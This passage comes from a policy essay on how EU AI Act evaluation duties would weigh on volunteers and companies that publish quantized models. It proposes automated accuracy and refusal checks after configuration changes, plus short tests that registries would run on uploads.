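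The burden would be heaviest for small publishers. The European Commission's Code suggests that evaluators usually need at least 20 business days for a rigorous evaluation, and a publisher with dozens of builds of one model might have to repeat that for each. The Code lets developers reuse earlier work that still applies, so the burden could be much lower. But a volunteer who had to do even a fraction of this work would probably stop publishing, and users with modest computers would have fewer models to choose from.

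The EU has tried to avoid this kind of burden. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson who argued that businesses making small modifications should not be "unduly burdened" with all of a provider's duties. Small companies that sign the Code can also use simplified procedures. According to DLA Piper, a model may be exempt from the Act's general-purpose duties if it has a genuinely free and open-source licence, its developer doesn't make money from it, and the weights, architecture and usage information are public.

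A general duty to check models after any important change to the deployed configuration, with quantization as a named example, would be better than a rule about precision alone. Such changes, including those to the weights, cache or chat template, would trigger a short automated comparison of accuracy and refusals. The company would run a fuller assessment only if the results fell outside limits it had set beforehand. The EU could introduce much of this for systemic-risk models by adding quantization to the Code's examples of material changes and trigger points.

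For other models, the testing duty should fall mainly on companies that serve quantized versions to many customers. They have the hardware to run the tests, earn money from the service and control settings that the person who quantized the model may never see. Volunteers could have a lighter duty to name the source model and quantization method and to say clearly whether they tested the result.

People who download a volunteer's file would get less protection under this arrangement. The registries that distribute these files could partly make up for this by running a short test on each upload and publishing the score. A programming test as short as Patodiya's would catch badly broken coding models, and a registry could run it without charging the volunteer.
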